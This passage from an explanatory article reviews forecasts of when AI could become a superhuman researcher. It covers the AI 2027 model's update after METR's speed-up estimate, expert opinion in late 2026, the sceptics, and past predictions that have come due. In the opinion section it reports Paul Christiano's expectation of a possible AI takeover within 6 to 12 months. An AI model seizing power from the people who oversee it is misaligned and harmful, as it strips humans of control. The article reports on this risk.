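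Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. One of their new methods keeps that model but discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate, which gives a date of February 2027 for a superhuman researcher. This is a legitimate way to update a forecast if the model is sound and something unlikely has happened. If the model is wrong, the few remaining simulations may match for the wrong reasons, and the date deserves little confidence. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the whole model, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

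### Opinion in late 2026

*Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post about these forecasts, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. It also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

In September more than 20 researchers had given a more cautious view, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Exame reported that, according to their paper, some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months. This forecast is about the help engineers might have, and it doesn't show how much longer superhuman intelligence would take.

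Sceptics mostly doubt that ability at AI research would spread quickly to everything else. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management, said that a scenario like AI 2027 would require AI with many more practical skills to handle the complexity of the real world, and that the world's inertia would delay any complete transformation of society, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called AI 2027 a work of fiction. Murray made his remarks in early 2026, before METR's report, but the report doesn't address his objection because it concerns progress on well-specified tasks at one company. His point about society is easier to accept than the one about skills, since a superhuman system could exist for years before it changed most people's lives.

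### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet score forecasts of how long AI will take to go from human level to superhuman, because no general system has clearly reached human level. If one does so in 2029, Müller and Bostrom's thirty-year question will remain open until 2059. However, several related predictions have reached their target dates.

In 1972, the computer scientist Donald Michie polled the audience at a London lecture series, and most people correctly thought human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. In late 2024, Elon Musk wrongly predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. GPT-5, which was out by then, scored zero for storing new information. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Musk's prediction and one by Dario Amodei, who expected AI "broadly better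 than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, a deadline that is still a year away.

If METR's estimate is right, forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were too low. The AI Futures team and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the acceleration is five months ahead of the original AI 2027 scenario. The first hard test of the scenario comes in March 2027, when AI in the scenario matches the best human coder at a fraction of the cost.
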